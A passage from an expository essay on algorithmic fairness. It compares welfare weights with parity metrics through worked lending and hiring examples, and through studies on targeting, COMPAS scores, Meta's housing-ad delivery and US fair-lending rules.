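The bank in the earlier example has one loan left and gives it to the applicant with $160,000 instead of the one with $20,000. If each would certainly gain $5,000, the decision fits only weights under which the poorer applicant's dollar counts at most about as much as the richer one's. (At η = 3 the limit is 1.3, because a dollar loses some of its value to the poorer applicant over the course of a $5,000 gain.)

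The reference ratios are all higher. They are 1.2 at η = 0.1, a value fitted to the American tax system, and 2.8 at η = 0.5, the upper end of what surveys about transfers usually find. They rise to 8 at η = 1, 15 at the Green Book's η = 1.3, and 512 at η = 3, a value implied by some people's choices between whole societies. The bank's decision conflicts with all five ratios. It is compatible with equal dollar weights, under which the two applicants tie, and it fits the libertarian weights in the earlier table, which count the richer person's dollar 12 times as much as the poorer person's.

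If the poorer applicant might default and lose $5,000, the assessor has to replace the $5,000 gain with the loan's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that would do the applicant as much good. With a 40% chance of default and logarithmic utility, this is about $380, less than the average gain of $1,000, because losing $5,000 lowers the applicant's utility more than gaining $5,000 raises it. The richer applicant's $5,000 divided by the certainty equivalent closely approximates the highest ratio of dollar weights consistent with the refusal.

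| η | Reference ratio, poorer to richer | Certainty equivalent, 40% chance of default | Highest ratio that fits, 40% chance | Highest ratio that fits, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | $940 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | $695 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 8 | $380 | 13 | 1.9 |
| 1.3 | 15 | $190 | 27 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 512 | −$890 | no limit | 3.4 |

At a 40% chance of default, the refusal is consistent with all five values of η. At η = 3 there is no limit, because the loan would do the applicant more harm than good, and at the other four values the reference ratio is below its limit. At a 20% chance, the refusal conflicts with every value except 0.1. The assessor would therefore learn more from checking the bank's estimate of default than from arguing at length about η.

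The table also assumes that η describes the curvature of the applicants' own utility. Utility could instead be logarithmic, with any η above 1 expressing extra concern for the poor. If the planner then multiplies each applicant's expected benefit by a weight based on their starting income, the certainty equivalent stays at $380 and the limit stays at 13. The refusal then conflicts with the ratios of 15 and 512, even at a 40% chance of default. If the planner instead applies the weights separately to each possible outcome, as Adler recommends, the results match the table again. Whether the refusal conflicts with the ratios can therefore depend on what η represents and how the planner applies the weights, which an assessor who reports only "η = 1.3" leaves out.

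Theories outside the power formula need their own check. Poverty weights with a line at $25,000 ignore the richer applicant's gain altogether, so they favour the poorer applicant whenever the expected gain is positive, and the average gain of $1,000 is. A fair report on this one decision might therefore read:

- it fits unweighted dollars at any of the three levels of risk
- it fits utilitarian weights with logarithmic utility if the chance of default is 40%, but not if it is 20%
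- it conflicts with poverty weights at all three levels

### How much weight it takes to justify targeting by need

Many public programmes rank people by how badly off they are, without asking how much the programme would help each of them. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, worked out how heavily a planner would have to weight the worst-off to prefer that approach. They used data from five randomised trials:

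- large one-off capital grants to very poor families in India
- job training in the United States
- a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery
- acupuncture for chronic headaches
- smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee

For each trial, they trained a model on the untreated group to predict how people would fare without the treatment. Risk-based targeting treats the people with the worst predicted outcomes. The alternative is to estimate the treatment's effect on each person and treat those with the largest effects. In four of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, while in the job-training trial risk and gain were almost unrelated. The estimates were very imprecise in every trial, and gains varied widely among people at the same level of risk.

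Sharma and Wilder compared the two approaches under three welfare functions. One weights everyone equally. Another, known as Nash welfare, adds up the logarithms of people's outcomes, so a given gain counts for more when the person's outcome is low. The third gives each person a weight proportional to

e^(α × risk percentile)

where the percentile runs from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest. The person at the 75th percentile then has e^(α/2) times the weight of the person at the 25th. The researchers raised α until risk-based targeting came out ahead, and stopped once this ratio reached 100.

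They also deleted 5% to 40% of the records in a way that distorted the estimated effects, to imitate data from non-randomised programmes. The next table gives the ratio of weights at which risk-based targeting does better, calculated from their values of α. "Accurate estimates" means that the researchers let the targeting rule use people's actual outcomes, which no real programme could do.

| Trial | Accurate estimates, 10% deleted | Accurate estimates, 30% deleted | Ordinary estimates, 10% deleted |
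|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in India | 70 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Job training | 26 | 5.8 | none up to 100 |
| Sore throat | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| Headaches | 43 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Class size | none up to 100 | none up to 100 | 4.5 |

With accurate estimates and little distortion, a planner would need huge weights on high-risk people to prefer risk-based targeting. But risk-based targeting does at least as well in two of the trials when estimates are ordinary, even under equal weights. Only the class-size trial gave statistically significant evidence for targeting by effect. Practitioners who target by need may therefore be choosing sensibly given poor data, and an assessor shouldn't infer from that choice that they are strongly concerned for the worst-off.

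Sharma and Wilder observe that, where targeting by effect works at all, α almost always has to be at least 3, which corresponds to a ratio of about 4.5. They call such weights relatively extreme. About a fifth of their non-zero values of α are below 3, all of them in cases where at least 20% of the records were deleted. Whether 4.5 is extreme also depends on how much the two people's circumstances differ. If the person at the 25th percentile of risk had four times the income of the person at the 75th, the Green Book's formula would give a ratio of 6.1. If that person had only twice the income, a ratio of 4.5 would require an η of about 2.2, well above any official value. People who enrol in a job-training programme for the poor are probably closer to the second case.

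The Kenyan trial shows the same conflict on a larger scale. In the 2022 version by Haushofer and colleagues, the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption consumed 45% less per person than the half with the largest predicted gains, but the transfer's effect was 64% larger in the second group. A planner about as averse to inequality as logarithmic utility implies would still have chosen at least as many of the households with the largest gains as of the poorest.

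### Revising the classifier

If the implied weights conflict with the reference weights, the assessor can recommend a different rule:

accept an applicant if weight × expected benefit > cut-off

The bank now takes each applicant's weight from the references, ranks applicants by weighted benefit, and lends down the list until its budget is used up. The planner in Hu and Chen's proof hands out loans in the same order, so the new decisions are optimal for the chosen weights if the benefit estimates are right and all loans are the same size. If loans differ in size, the bank should divide each weighted benefit by the size of the loan before ranking.

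For a lender, the rule amounts to a different threshold for each kind of applicant. Write p for the chance of repayment, G for the gain in utility if the borrower repays, L for the loss if the borrower defaults, w for the weight and t for the cut-off. The expected benefit is pG − (1 − p)L, so the bank should lend if

p > (t/w + L)/(G + L)

With logarithmic utility, a loan that brings a gain or a loss of $5,000, and a cut-off of 0.02, the thresholds are as follows.

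| Applicant | Utility weight | Lowest chance of repayment that gets a loan |
|---|---|---|
| $160,000 | 1 | 83% |
| $20,000 | 1 | 60% |
| $20,000 | 2 | 58% |
| $20,000 | 10 | 57% |

Both applicants have a weight of 1 in the first two rows, so the large difference between them comes from the benefits. Raising the poorer applicant's weight tenfold lowers the threshold by only about three percentage points. However high the weight, the threshold can't fall below L/(G + L), or 56% here, because below that point the loan harms the borrower on average. A lender that follows this rule therefore can't help poor people with loans they are likely to default on.

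The assessor can give the bank's profits their own weight, as in Kasy's compromise, by adding the weighted expected profit on each loan to the left-hand side.

The rule also requires someone to choose a weight from a wide range. They can run the rule at both ends of the range to see which decisions change. In the earlier example of two loans and four applicants, the first applicant still gets a loan and the fourth still doesn't if the weight of the last two is doubled. Only the choice between the second and the third depends on the weights, so the bank can focus its ethical argument on that choice.

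To design a policy with Björkegren and colleagues' method, the designer must decide which traits may affect the weights before choosing them. The designer might let weights depend on income and household size but not on ethnicity, while still using ethnicity to estimate who would benefit. If the law forbids a lender to use ethnicity for either purpose, the lender must estimate both benefits and weights from the remaining traits.

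### Making welfare the goal of training

The revision rule leaves the bank's predictions alone and changes only what it does with them. Rosenfeld and Xu discuss this "divide and conquer" approach as an alternative to their own and doubt that it is enough. They want the designer to train the classifier itself to maximise

average of w(x) × u(x, y, decision)

where x describes the person, y is the outcome that the classifier tries to predict, u is the person's utility and w is a weight that the planner chooses. Ordinary accuracy not only weights everyone equally but also assumes that everyone gets one unit of utility from a correct prediction and none from a wrong one. On that measure, a correct refusal does a loan applicant as much good as a correct approval, which few applicants would accept.

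They propose moving away from accuracy gradually. The designer first weights correct predictions by how much they matter to each person, then accounts for limits on what the system can give out, and finally accounts for people's own choices. They illustrate why this is needed with a school that trains a model to predict which students would pass an exam if they had extra help. Some selected students may turn the help down and leave places empty, others may exaggerate their qualifications to get in, and the model does not account for how much passing would benefit each student.

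Retraining seems most justified when people respond to the classifier or when the model is too simple to predict well for everybody. A simple model has to make errors somewhere, and ordinary training doesn't put them where they do least harm. If the predictions are accurate for every kind of applicant and nobody changes their behaviour, applying the weights afterwards gives the same decisions with much less work. Rosenfeld and Xu concede that economists and machine-learning researchers will still need to do some of their work separately. They also mention Amartya Sen's alternative to welfare economics, which is to ask what people are able to do and be.

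Other researchers have turned the general idea into specific training methods, which differ mainly in where the weights come from.

Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, keep accuracy as the goal but add a minimum level of welfare:

minimise prediction error, subject to average of bᵢ^α ≥ τ

Here bᵢ is person i's benefit, τ is the minimum, and α (unrelated to Sharma and Wilder's α) is between 0 and 1. The justification given for the formula is a thought experiment from Rawls, in which you choose between classifiers without knowing which of the affected people you will be. A cautious person in that position would prefer benefits of 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3 for five people to a benefit of 0.8 for each. A measure based on equality alone would rank the second option higher, although it leaves four of the five people worse off by at least 0.1 and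 the other better off by only 0.02.

The exponent α determines the degree of inequality aversion. The weight on an extra unit of benefit is proportional to b^(α − 1), where b is the person's benefit, so α = 1 − γ in the prioritarian formula. They compare several standard models using α = 0.8, which corresponds to a γ of 0.2. This is milder than the 0.48 that Layard and Oparina found in their British survey. In the experiment on COMPAS data, the benefit is 0 for a wrong unfavourable prediction, 1 for a correct prediction, and 1.5 for a wrong favourable prediction. With α = 0.8, correcting an unfair refusal adds 1 to the total, and accepting someone unqualified instead of refusing them adds 0.38, a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

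As Heidari and colleagues raised the minimum τ, accuracy and inequality both fell, and so did the gaps between racial groups in false positive and false negative rates. But giving everyone the favourable prediction maximises this kind of welfare, and at high values of τ the classifier came close to doing so. A lender with a fixed number of loans can't do that, so it would have to add its budget as a constraint. The benefits also depend only on whether a person got what they deserved or better. A loan to a qualified millionaire counts as much as one to a qualified cleaner, so the method would not correct the weights in the example of the two applicants.

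Cousins, in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, avoids defining benefits at all. Most training methods already minimise a loss, such as the share of wrong predictions, and he combines the losses of different groups into a measure of harm that he calls malfare:

malfare = (Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ^p)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1

Each wᵢ is a group's fixed weight, such as its share of the population. At p = 1, malfare is the average loss, and as p increases it approaches the loss of the worst-served group. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and one classifier makes errors for 10% of A and 30% of B, while another makes errors for 21% of each. At p = 1 the first classifier is better, with malfare of 0.20 against 0.21. At p = 2 the second is better, because the first's malfare rises to 0.22 while the second's stays at 0.21. The effective weight on a group's loss is proportional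 to wᵢ × loss^(p − 1), so at p = 2 the first classifier's errors in group B count three times as much as those in group A.

Cousins shows that turning losses into accuracies and maximising welfare isn't equivalent to working with the losses directly, except when the planner cares only about the average or only about the worst-off group. In the example, the accuracies are 90% for group A and 70% for group B. A planner who maximises the sum of their logarithms gives group B only 1.3 times the weight of group A, and prefers the first classifier.

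He tested malfare on American census data, training a classifier to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The sample was 85% white, and with p = 1 the classifier performed poorly for small groups. Raising p generally reduced the training losses of the black and Native American groups and increased those of the white and Asian groups. The improvements were less reliable on new data, because the smallest groups contained only about 400 people. The weights depend on how badly the classifier serves a group, which may have little to do with how badly off its members are. A group of wealthy people with unusual finances would get a high weight if the classifier often misjudged them.

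In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) let the method determine the weights. They consider all the rules under which one group can gain only if the other loses. Each of these rules maximises a weighted sum of the two groups' welfare for some pair of weights. They then select the rule that is least unfair by whatever measure the planner prefers. They regard this as more transparent than fixing the weights in advance, which they think would be hard to justify to the public.

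They applied it to 335 finalists, about a quarter of them women, for an entrepreneurship programme in North America that had at most 150 places. They measured welfare as the predicted share who would later work in a start-up. The next table shows the results from one of their two sets of applicant traits.

| How the rule was chosen | Women | Men | Weight on women's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 37.6% | 27.2% | 0.27 |
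| Smallest gap in acceptance rates | 43.3% | 20.8% | 0.92 |
| Highest total welfare, without using sex and with women gaining at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% | 0.27 |

The last rule is worse for both sexes than the first, which is the kind of outcome that Viviano and Bradic want to rule out. But the weights behind the second rule deserve a closer look. Women make up about 27% of the applicants, so a weight of 0.27 counts each person equally, while 0.92 counts each woman's outcome about 34 times as much as each man's. Hardly any theory would support such a ratio. The planner never chose it, because it followed from the measure of unfairness. The method therefore doesn't remove the need to defend the weights, and an assessor should calculate them and compare them with the references as for any other classifier. (Such a figure is only approximate, since a small set of possible rules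 means that many different weights lead to the same one.)

### Weights on people's preferences in AI training

Researchers have also begun to use welfare weights in training language models. Developers often train these models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Because human judgments are expensive, another model may predict most of them, and it predicts some people's preferences more accurately than others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats the limited number of human judgments as the good to allocate. Its method repeatedly selects the question with the largest estimated gain in social welfare. It can give more weight to a group that the developer designates, to people whose preferences the data represent badly, or to both.

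In simulations with a budget for 20% of the answers, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people raised the accuracy score of that group's data by 9 to 10 percentage points, but lowered the average score and the score of the worst-represented tenth. Adding strong concern for badly represented people reversed part of those losses, but somewhat lowered the chosen group's score.

The experiment also shows that inferring weights from allocations can mislead. When the designated tenth had double weight, it received more than a third of the human answers. An observer who inferred the group's weight from its share of the answers would have concluded that the developer valued its members about five times as much as everyone else, when the true ratio was two.

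## Where welfare weights and parity metrics disagree

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Each group consists of 50 people with $160,000 and 50 people with $20,000. A loan would leave any of them $5,000 better off, and all of them would repay. The bank can make 100 loans and gives them all to the richer applicants.

The approval rate is 50% in each group, so demographic parity holds. Half of the applicants who would repay in each group get a loan, which satisfies equal opportunity, and every borrower repays, which satisfies predictive parity. Because the groups are identical, any statistic is the same in both. But the decisions are optimal only if a richer applicant's utility counts at least 7.25 times as much as a poorer applicant's, as in the earlier example of two applicants.

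A lending policy that maximises welfare can also fail parity metrics. Suppose that group A has 30 applicants with $20,000 and 70 with $160,000, while group B has 60 with $20,000 and 40 with $160,000. The bank can make 90 loans. A planner who counts everyone's utility equally lends to the 90 poorer applicants, because a loan benefits them more. The approval rates are then 30% in group A and 60% in group B, so demographic parity fails. Equal opportunity fails by the same margin, since everyone would repay. To equalise the approval rates, the planner would have to move 15 loans from poorer people in group B to richer people in group A, and the total benefit would fall by 14%.

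Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) studied such conflicts more generally in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*. They used alpha fairness, which is computer scientists' name for the power formula behind prioritarian weights. Maximising alpha fairness justifies demographic parity or equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates) under some conditions, but it often requires departing from both. They found predictive parity to be of limited use.

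### Tightening a parity constraint

The conflict in the second example disappears if the planner gives group A's members enough extra weight. Hu and Chen (2020) found a conflict that no positive group weights can remove. They showed that a stricter parity constraint can reduce the number of people in each group who receive a positive decision, while also making the classifier less accurate.

They worked with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary between, say, past borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted. It tries to keep a clear strip, called the margin, on either side of the boundary. The soft-margin version lets some people fall inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary, at a penalty. Hu and Chen added the constraint

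|average of (group − average group) × distance from the boundary| ≤ tolerance

where "group" is 0 or 1, and the distance is positive on the side that gets loans. If one group tends to be further on the good side, the left-hand side is large. A smaller tolerance therefore means a stricter constraint.

The solution gives each person in the data a number between zero and a fixed maximum. The number is zero for people the classifier gets right by a comfortable margin and at the maximum for people it gets wrong. As the tolerance changes, these numbers change linearly, and over some range nobody changes category. Within that range, the boundary shifts and the classifier's loss rises, but every applicant's decision stays the same. An official could therefore report progress on fairness across the range even though nobody is better off.

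At certain tolerances, which Hu and Chen call breakpoints, a person changes category. Suppose that tightening the constraint causes one woman who would have repaid to lose her loan, and nobody gains one. Women as a group are then worse off, men are no better off, and the lender's classifier is less accurate. A series of such steps can leave both groups with fewer loans. A decision-maker who always prefers the stricter constraint therefore violates the Pareto principle.

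Hu and Chen tested this on the Adult dataset of American census records by predicting who earned more than $50,000 and treating the prediction as if it decided who got credit. Above a tolerance of about 0.175, the fairness constraint made no difference. Below that, tightening the constraint generally gave more women and fewer men a positive decision, as its designers would hope. But neither group's share of positive decisions moved steadily in one direction, and at some points both fell. Someone who cared about welfare might prefer a tolerance of about 0.045 to one of 0.015.

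Welfare in this experiment is the share of a group that gets a positive decision. The result holds for any planner who cares at all about each group's share, since that planner would reject an outcome in which both shares are lower. It may not hold if some people benefit more than others, because a group could receive fewer loans and still be better off if the loans went to people who needed them more. Group totals can also hide people who gained between the two tolerances.

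The computed breakpoints are only approximate, because the method counts everyone at the maximum as misclassified. In a soft-margin support vector machine, a person can also reach the maximum by being on the right side of the boundary but too close to it.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2021) gives a simpler example with the same kind of outcome and no support vector machine. A bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default, so it lends to anyone with more than a two-in-three chance of repaying. When the example is scaled up to 84 applicants per group, group A has 56 people with a 75% chance of repaying and 28 with a 25% chance. Group B has 28 people who are certain to repay and 56 who are certain to default.

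| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans without a constraint | 56 | 28 |
| Repayers who get one | 42 of 49 (86%) | 28 of 28 (100%) |
| Loans under equal opportunity | 56 | 24 |
| Repayers who get one | 42 of 49 (86%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The bank could close the gap by lending to the risky applicants in group A, but each extra repayer there comes with three defaulters. It loses less by refusing four people in group B who would certainly have repaid, so it does that instead. Group B, which already had half as many loans as group A, now has even fewer. Group A gains nothing, and the bank's profit falls from 42 to 38.

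Ben-Porat and colleagues trace the harm to a mismatch between the regulator's measure of disadvantage and people's true utilities. Group B was worse off from the start by number of loans, but group A was worse off when considering only repayers, as equal opportunity does. They prove that if the same group is worse off by both the regulator's measure and true utility, equalising the regulator's measure cannot harm that group. The bank's profit from each group is highest at the level it would choose freely, so the most profitable common level lies between the two groups' original levels, and the lower group moves up.

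This seems to contradict Hu and Chen's result that both groups can lose. However, Ben-Porat and colleagues let the bank set a separate rule for each group, while Hu and Chen's classifier has one boundary for everyone and only approximates parity. Losses for both groups may therefore come more from restrictions on the classifier than from parity itself. Lenders cannot avoid the restriction to a single boundary where the law forbids separate rules for each group.

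### Parity in Meta's advertising

In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to change how it delivers housing ads. Its system now adjusts the bids for each ad so that the mix of men and women, and of racial groups, who see it is closer to the mix in the eligible audience. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system applied to only one ad in each pair.

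The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 tests on race, the mismatch between an ad's actual audience and its eligible audience was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But with the system, the average ad reached 9.82% fewer people, and the cost of reaching a given number rose by 12.02%. In four of the six tests of a hair-product ad that normally reached mostly black women, both groups being compared saw the ad less with the system than without it.

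Part of the problem is that the settlement counts impressions, the number of times an ad appears, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality. The settlement also lets Meta miss the target for a share of ads. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculate that if Meta left out the largest 19% of campaigns, 79% of impressions would go uncorrected.

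The researchers used small budgets of $20 and ads for other products labelled as housing, so the losses for real housing campaigns could be larger or smaller. They also found that splitting an advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Meta's design therefore caused the loss of reach, and a regulator could have caught it by also requiring that total reach not fall.

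### Kasy and Abebe's objections

In these examples, parity metrics do harm by reducing the number of people who benefit. Kasy and Abebe raise three objections that would apply even if that number stayed the same.

Their main objection is that inequality counts as fair under most fairness metrics as long as it reflects merit, by which they mean whatever the decision-maker wants. Suppose a lender knows only which group each applicant belongs to and lends to everyone because both groups are profitable. If repayment rates differ between the groups, predictive parity fails. The lender then learns to predict repayment perfectly and refuses everyone who would default. Predictive parity now holds because all borrowers in both groups repay, but some people can no longer get loans and access to credit has become more unequal.

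Another objection is that parity metrics cover only what happens inside the algorithm. In Kasy and Abebe's example, one group starts a unit of income behind the other, and a subsidy leads employers to hire everyone in that group, productive or not. Abolishing the subsidy restores predictive parity, since employers then hire only productive people from either group. But it also raises the variance of final incomes from 0.19 to 0.5, because the subsidy had been offsetting the initial income gap.

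Kasy and Abebe also object that comparisons between groups ignore inequality within them, as in the mirrored groups above. Meeting a metric can even make that inequality worse. For example, an employer who pays a wage of 0.7 might have four applicants in group A, with productivities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four in group B, with productivities of 1, 1, 2 and 2. The employer hires everyone except the person with zero productivity. The average productivity of those hired is 2 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so predictive parity fails.

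The employer can close the gap in two ways. Hiring the last person in group A would lower that group's average to 1.5 and cost 0.7 in profit. Refusing the two weaker workers in group B would raise that group's average to 2 and cost 0.6. A profit-maximising employer takes the cheaper option, so two people lose their jobs, no one else is hired, and incomes in group B become more unequal.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how, under predictive parity, the most profitable rule for a group may have an upper threshold. A bank using such a rule refuses the applicants most likely to repay and accepts those less likely to, which lowers the group's repayment rate to match the other group's. If the metric must also hold among people who are refused, the decision-maker's optimal choice is to sacrifice fairness within every group but one.

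### When profit, parity and welfare conflict

Kasy and Abebe give a general formula for such conflicts. Suppose a designer slightly changes the chance of a positive decision for people with features x. Three quantities determine the effect:

- profit: l(x) = expected merit − cost of a positive decision
- the parity gap: p(x) = (expected merit − average merit of those already accepted in the group) ÷ (share of all applicants who are in the group and accepted), with a minus sign for group B
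- welfare: n(x) = welfare weight × benefit

The total effect on profit is the average, over everyone, of each person's change in probability multiplied by l(x). Replacing l(x) with p(x) gives the effect on the parity gap (group A's average merit minus group B's), and replacing it with n(x) gives the effect on welfare.

In the example with eight workers, the relevant signs are as follows.

| Who becomes more likely to be hired | Profit | Parity gap | Welfare |
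|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, productivity 0 | falls | narrows | rises |
| Group B, productivity 1 | rises | widens | rises |

Both changes raise welfare, because a job benefits either worker, but they have opposite effects on profit and on the gap. Kasy and Abebe show that the three aims can conflict unless l, p and n are affine transformations of each other, meaning that each can be obtained from any other by multiplying by a constant and adding a constant. To rule out conflict in lending, applicants' benefit from a loan would have to rise in fixed proportion to the lender's profit. This seems unlikely, since people with high incomes are usually safer borrowers and need the money less.

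An auditor can use the formula to find the applicants on whom the welfare weights and the parity metric disagree. If n(x) is positive and p(x) would widen the gap only for low-income applicants in one group, the disagreement is limited to those applicants.

### An illustration with COMPAS

Kasy and Abebe applied these ideas to the COMPAS reoffending scores, comparing the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. In one, black defendants' scores fall by a point and white defendants' rise by a point. In the other, the score perfectly predicts who will reoffend within two years. They used a causal forest to estimate how a score above 4 affects time in jail.

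| | Adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended among those scoring above 4, black / white | 67% / 55% | 64% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Average days in jail, black / white | 49.1 / 36.9 | 53.0 / 29.5 | 65.9 / 42.9 |
| Difference in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Spread of the middle half of defendants, in days | 24 | 25 | 60 |

Predictive parity improves from left to right. Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality increases at the same time, both between and within the racial groups. The figures only partly support this conclusion. The gap between black and white defendants almost doubles in the first step but shrinks slightly in the second. The spread among all defendants hardly changes in the first step and more than doubles in the second.

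The estimates are also fragile. They assume that defendants with the same recorded features differ in their scores only by chance, which the researchers call a strong assumption. Average jail time rises by 13 days in the last step, even though slightly fewer people score above 4 and the estimated effect of a high score is similar for nearly everyone. Some of that rise, and perhaps some of the wider spread, probably comes from how the researchers filled in jail times for the imagined scenarios. The table is more useful as a demonstration that parity and equality can move in opposite directions than as a forecast.

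### Profit and fairness metrics

In his 2024 review, Kasy takes the first objection further and argues that most fairness metrics measure departures from profit maximisation. He proves that when merit is either 0 or 1, the gap between two groups in the share of repayers who get loans is at most

R/min(c, 1 − c) × (1/a + 1/b)

Here c is the cost of a positive decision, a and b are the shares of all applicants who are repayers in group A and in group B, and R is the lender's lost profit per applicant. If c is 0.5 and a and b are both 25%, the gap can't exceed 16 percentage points when R is 0.01, or 1.6 points when R is 0.001. Similar limits hold for false positive rates and predictive parity, so the conflicts between metrics shrink as R approaches zero.

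But R measures the shortfall from what a lender with perfect foresight would earn. A real lender that uses its data as well as possible may still fall far short of that, and then the bound allows large gaps. Kasy's theorem therefore shows that a nearly perfect predictor will pass these tests, but not that every profit-seeking lender will. The dispute over COMPAS arose because prediction was poor.

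Unlike the other metrics, demographic parity makes no allowance for merit. Kasy places it between those metrics and a real concern for equal welfare. It falls short of that concern because giving two groups the same number of loans leaves any earlier gap between them in place.

### People who prefer errors

Metrics based on error rates suggest that an error is bad for the person it affects. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, John Patty and Elizabeth Penn show that this need not be true. Compared with a perfect classifier, they write a person's expected gain as

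chance of a positive outcome × λ × false negative rate + chance of a negative outcome × γ × false positive rate

where λ (lambda) is what the person gains from a false negative and γ is what they gain from a false positive. (This γ has nothing to do with the strength of a prioritarian's concern for the badly off.) If both are negative, more accuracy is better for the person. If both are positive, as for someone who wants to keep their behaviour hidden, more accuracy is worse.

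One kind of error usually harms a loan applicant and the other helps them. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of being able to repay, loses 10 from a wrongful refusal and gains 10 from a loan they will default on. If both error rates are 10%, the applicant's expected gain is zero. If the false negative rate is 30% and the false positive rate is 40%, it is 0.5, so the applicant prefers the much less accurate classifier. An applicant whom default would ruin has a negative γ and would prefer the more accurate one. An assessor therefore can't tell from an improvement in accuracy alone whether applicants are better off.

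Patty and Penn also prove a result in favour of parity. A classifier is envy-free if nobody, knowing their own circumstances, would do better by belonging to the other group. When there are only two possible decisions and people's preferences don't depend on their group, a classifier is envy-free exactly when its error rates are equal across groups. This gives error-rate metrics a basis in people's own preferences, without comparing one person's utility with another's. The equivalence fails when there are three or more possible decisions, such as when a bank can refuse a loan or offer it at either of two interest rates.

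### The case for parity metrics

Welfare weights can also fail to reveal a large disparity. Suppose a bank has 100 white and 100 black applicants who are alike in income, need and chance of repayment. It has 100 loans and gives them all to the white applicants. Any other allocation of the loans would produce the same total benefit, so this one is optimal under equal weights. If the assessor looks for weights that make it strictly best, they learn only that white applicants must have a higher weight than black applicants, and the difference could be tiny. Comparing approval rates shows the disparity directly, since they are 100% for white applicants and 0% for black applicants.

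An assessor could add a rule that similar people must have similar chances whatever their race. That rule would catch the bank, but it is itself a parity requirement.

Parity metrics can also reveal why a classifier treats people badly. Despite his criticism, Kasy thinks bias is worth studying as one of the mechanisms that produce unequal welfare. He cites a health-care algorithm that gave black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it measured health by the cost of care. Comparing equally sick patients exposed the fault without anyone having to estimate how much treatment would have improved their lives.

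Parity also fits anti-discrimination law better than welfare weights do. American law has often treated it as a sign of discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The Dutch national human rights institute has a framework for assessing discrimination when an organisation uses profiling to select people for closer investigation. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), it calls for a check that amounts to demographic parity.

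In American lending, however, this argument has recently become weaker. The consumer group NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts that the regulation under the act had recognised an "effects test" since 1977, which let regulators challenge a neutral-looking rule because of its unequal results. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing the test, effective July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* reports that the bureau argues the act doesn't permit such tests. NCLC replies that this contradicts 50 years of law and practice.

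The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that mortgage lenders can still be liable for unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unaffected. An assessor of a mortgage classifier therefore still has a legal reason to compare approval rates, while for a credit card classifier the reason now has to come from state law or ethics. In both cases, no American statute would support a court claim based only on welfare weights.

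Parity metrics have the practical advantage of not requiring an estimate of utility. An auditor can check demographic parity from a list of decisions and group memberships, while implied weights depend on assumptions about default and the curvature of utility that can reverse the result. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that parity metrics can still be read as assuming something about utility. Equalising average utility across groups gives demographic parity if a loan is worth exactly one unit to everyone, and equal opportunity if it is worth something only to people who repay. Such an assumption is usually crude, but it is the same for every lender, so no lender can adjust it to improve its own result.

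*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) partly combines the two approaches. It replaces error rates with the expected utility of the people affected and allows principles other than equality, such as Rawls's concern for the worst-off. It then derives the decision-maker's best rule for any degree of fairness, from none to full, whereas most earlier results covered only full parity. Seeing the intermediate options should help a designer avoid Hu and Chen's problem, since the strictest setting is no longer the default. The designer still has to estimate the utilities.

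### Gaps as wrongs in themselves

All these arguments treat parity as a means to something else. One can also hold that a gap between groups is wrong whatever it does to anyone's welfare. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, connects several parity metrics with moral principles that don't rest on maximising welfare:

- If designers are responsible only for what they intend, the relevant metrics are demographic and predictive parity, which concern the classifications themselves.
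- If the aim is to protect people from undeserved harm, one should compare false positive rates for punishments and false negative rates for benefits such as loans.
- If people should get what they have earned, one should compare members of different groups who have made similar efforts.
- A libertarian would object only to gaps larger than those that existed beforehand.

This helps an assessor make the choice among metrics that the impossibility theorems require, but each principle has drawbacks. Leben notes that the second principle would allow any amount of inequality in undeserved benefits, such as a court's mistaken release of dangerous prisoners. The third requires someone to decide which traits reflect effort, and theories of justice divide over the same question.

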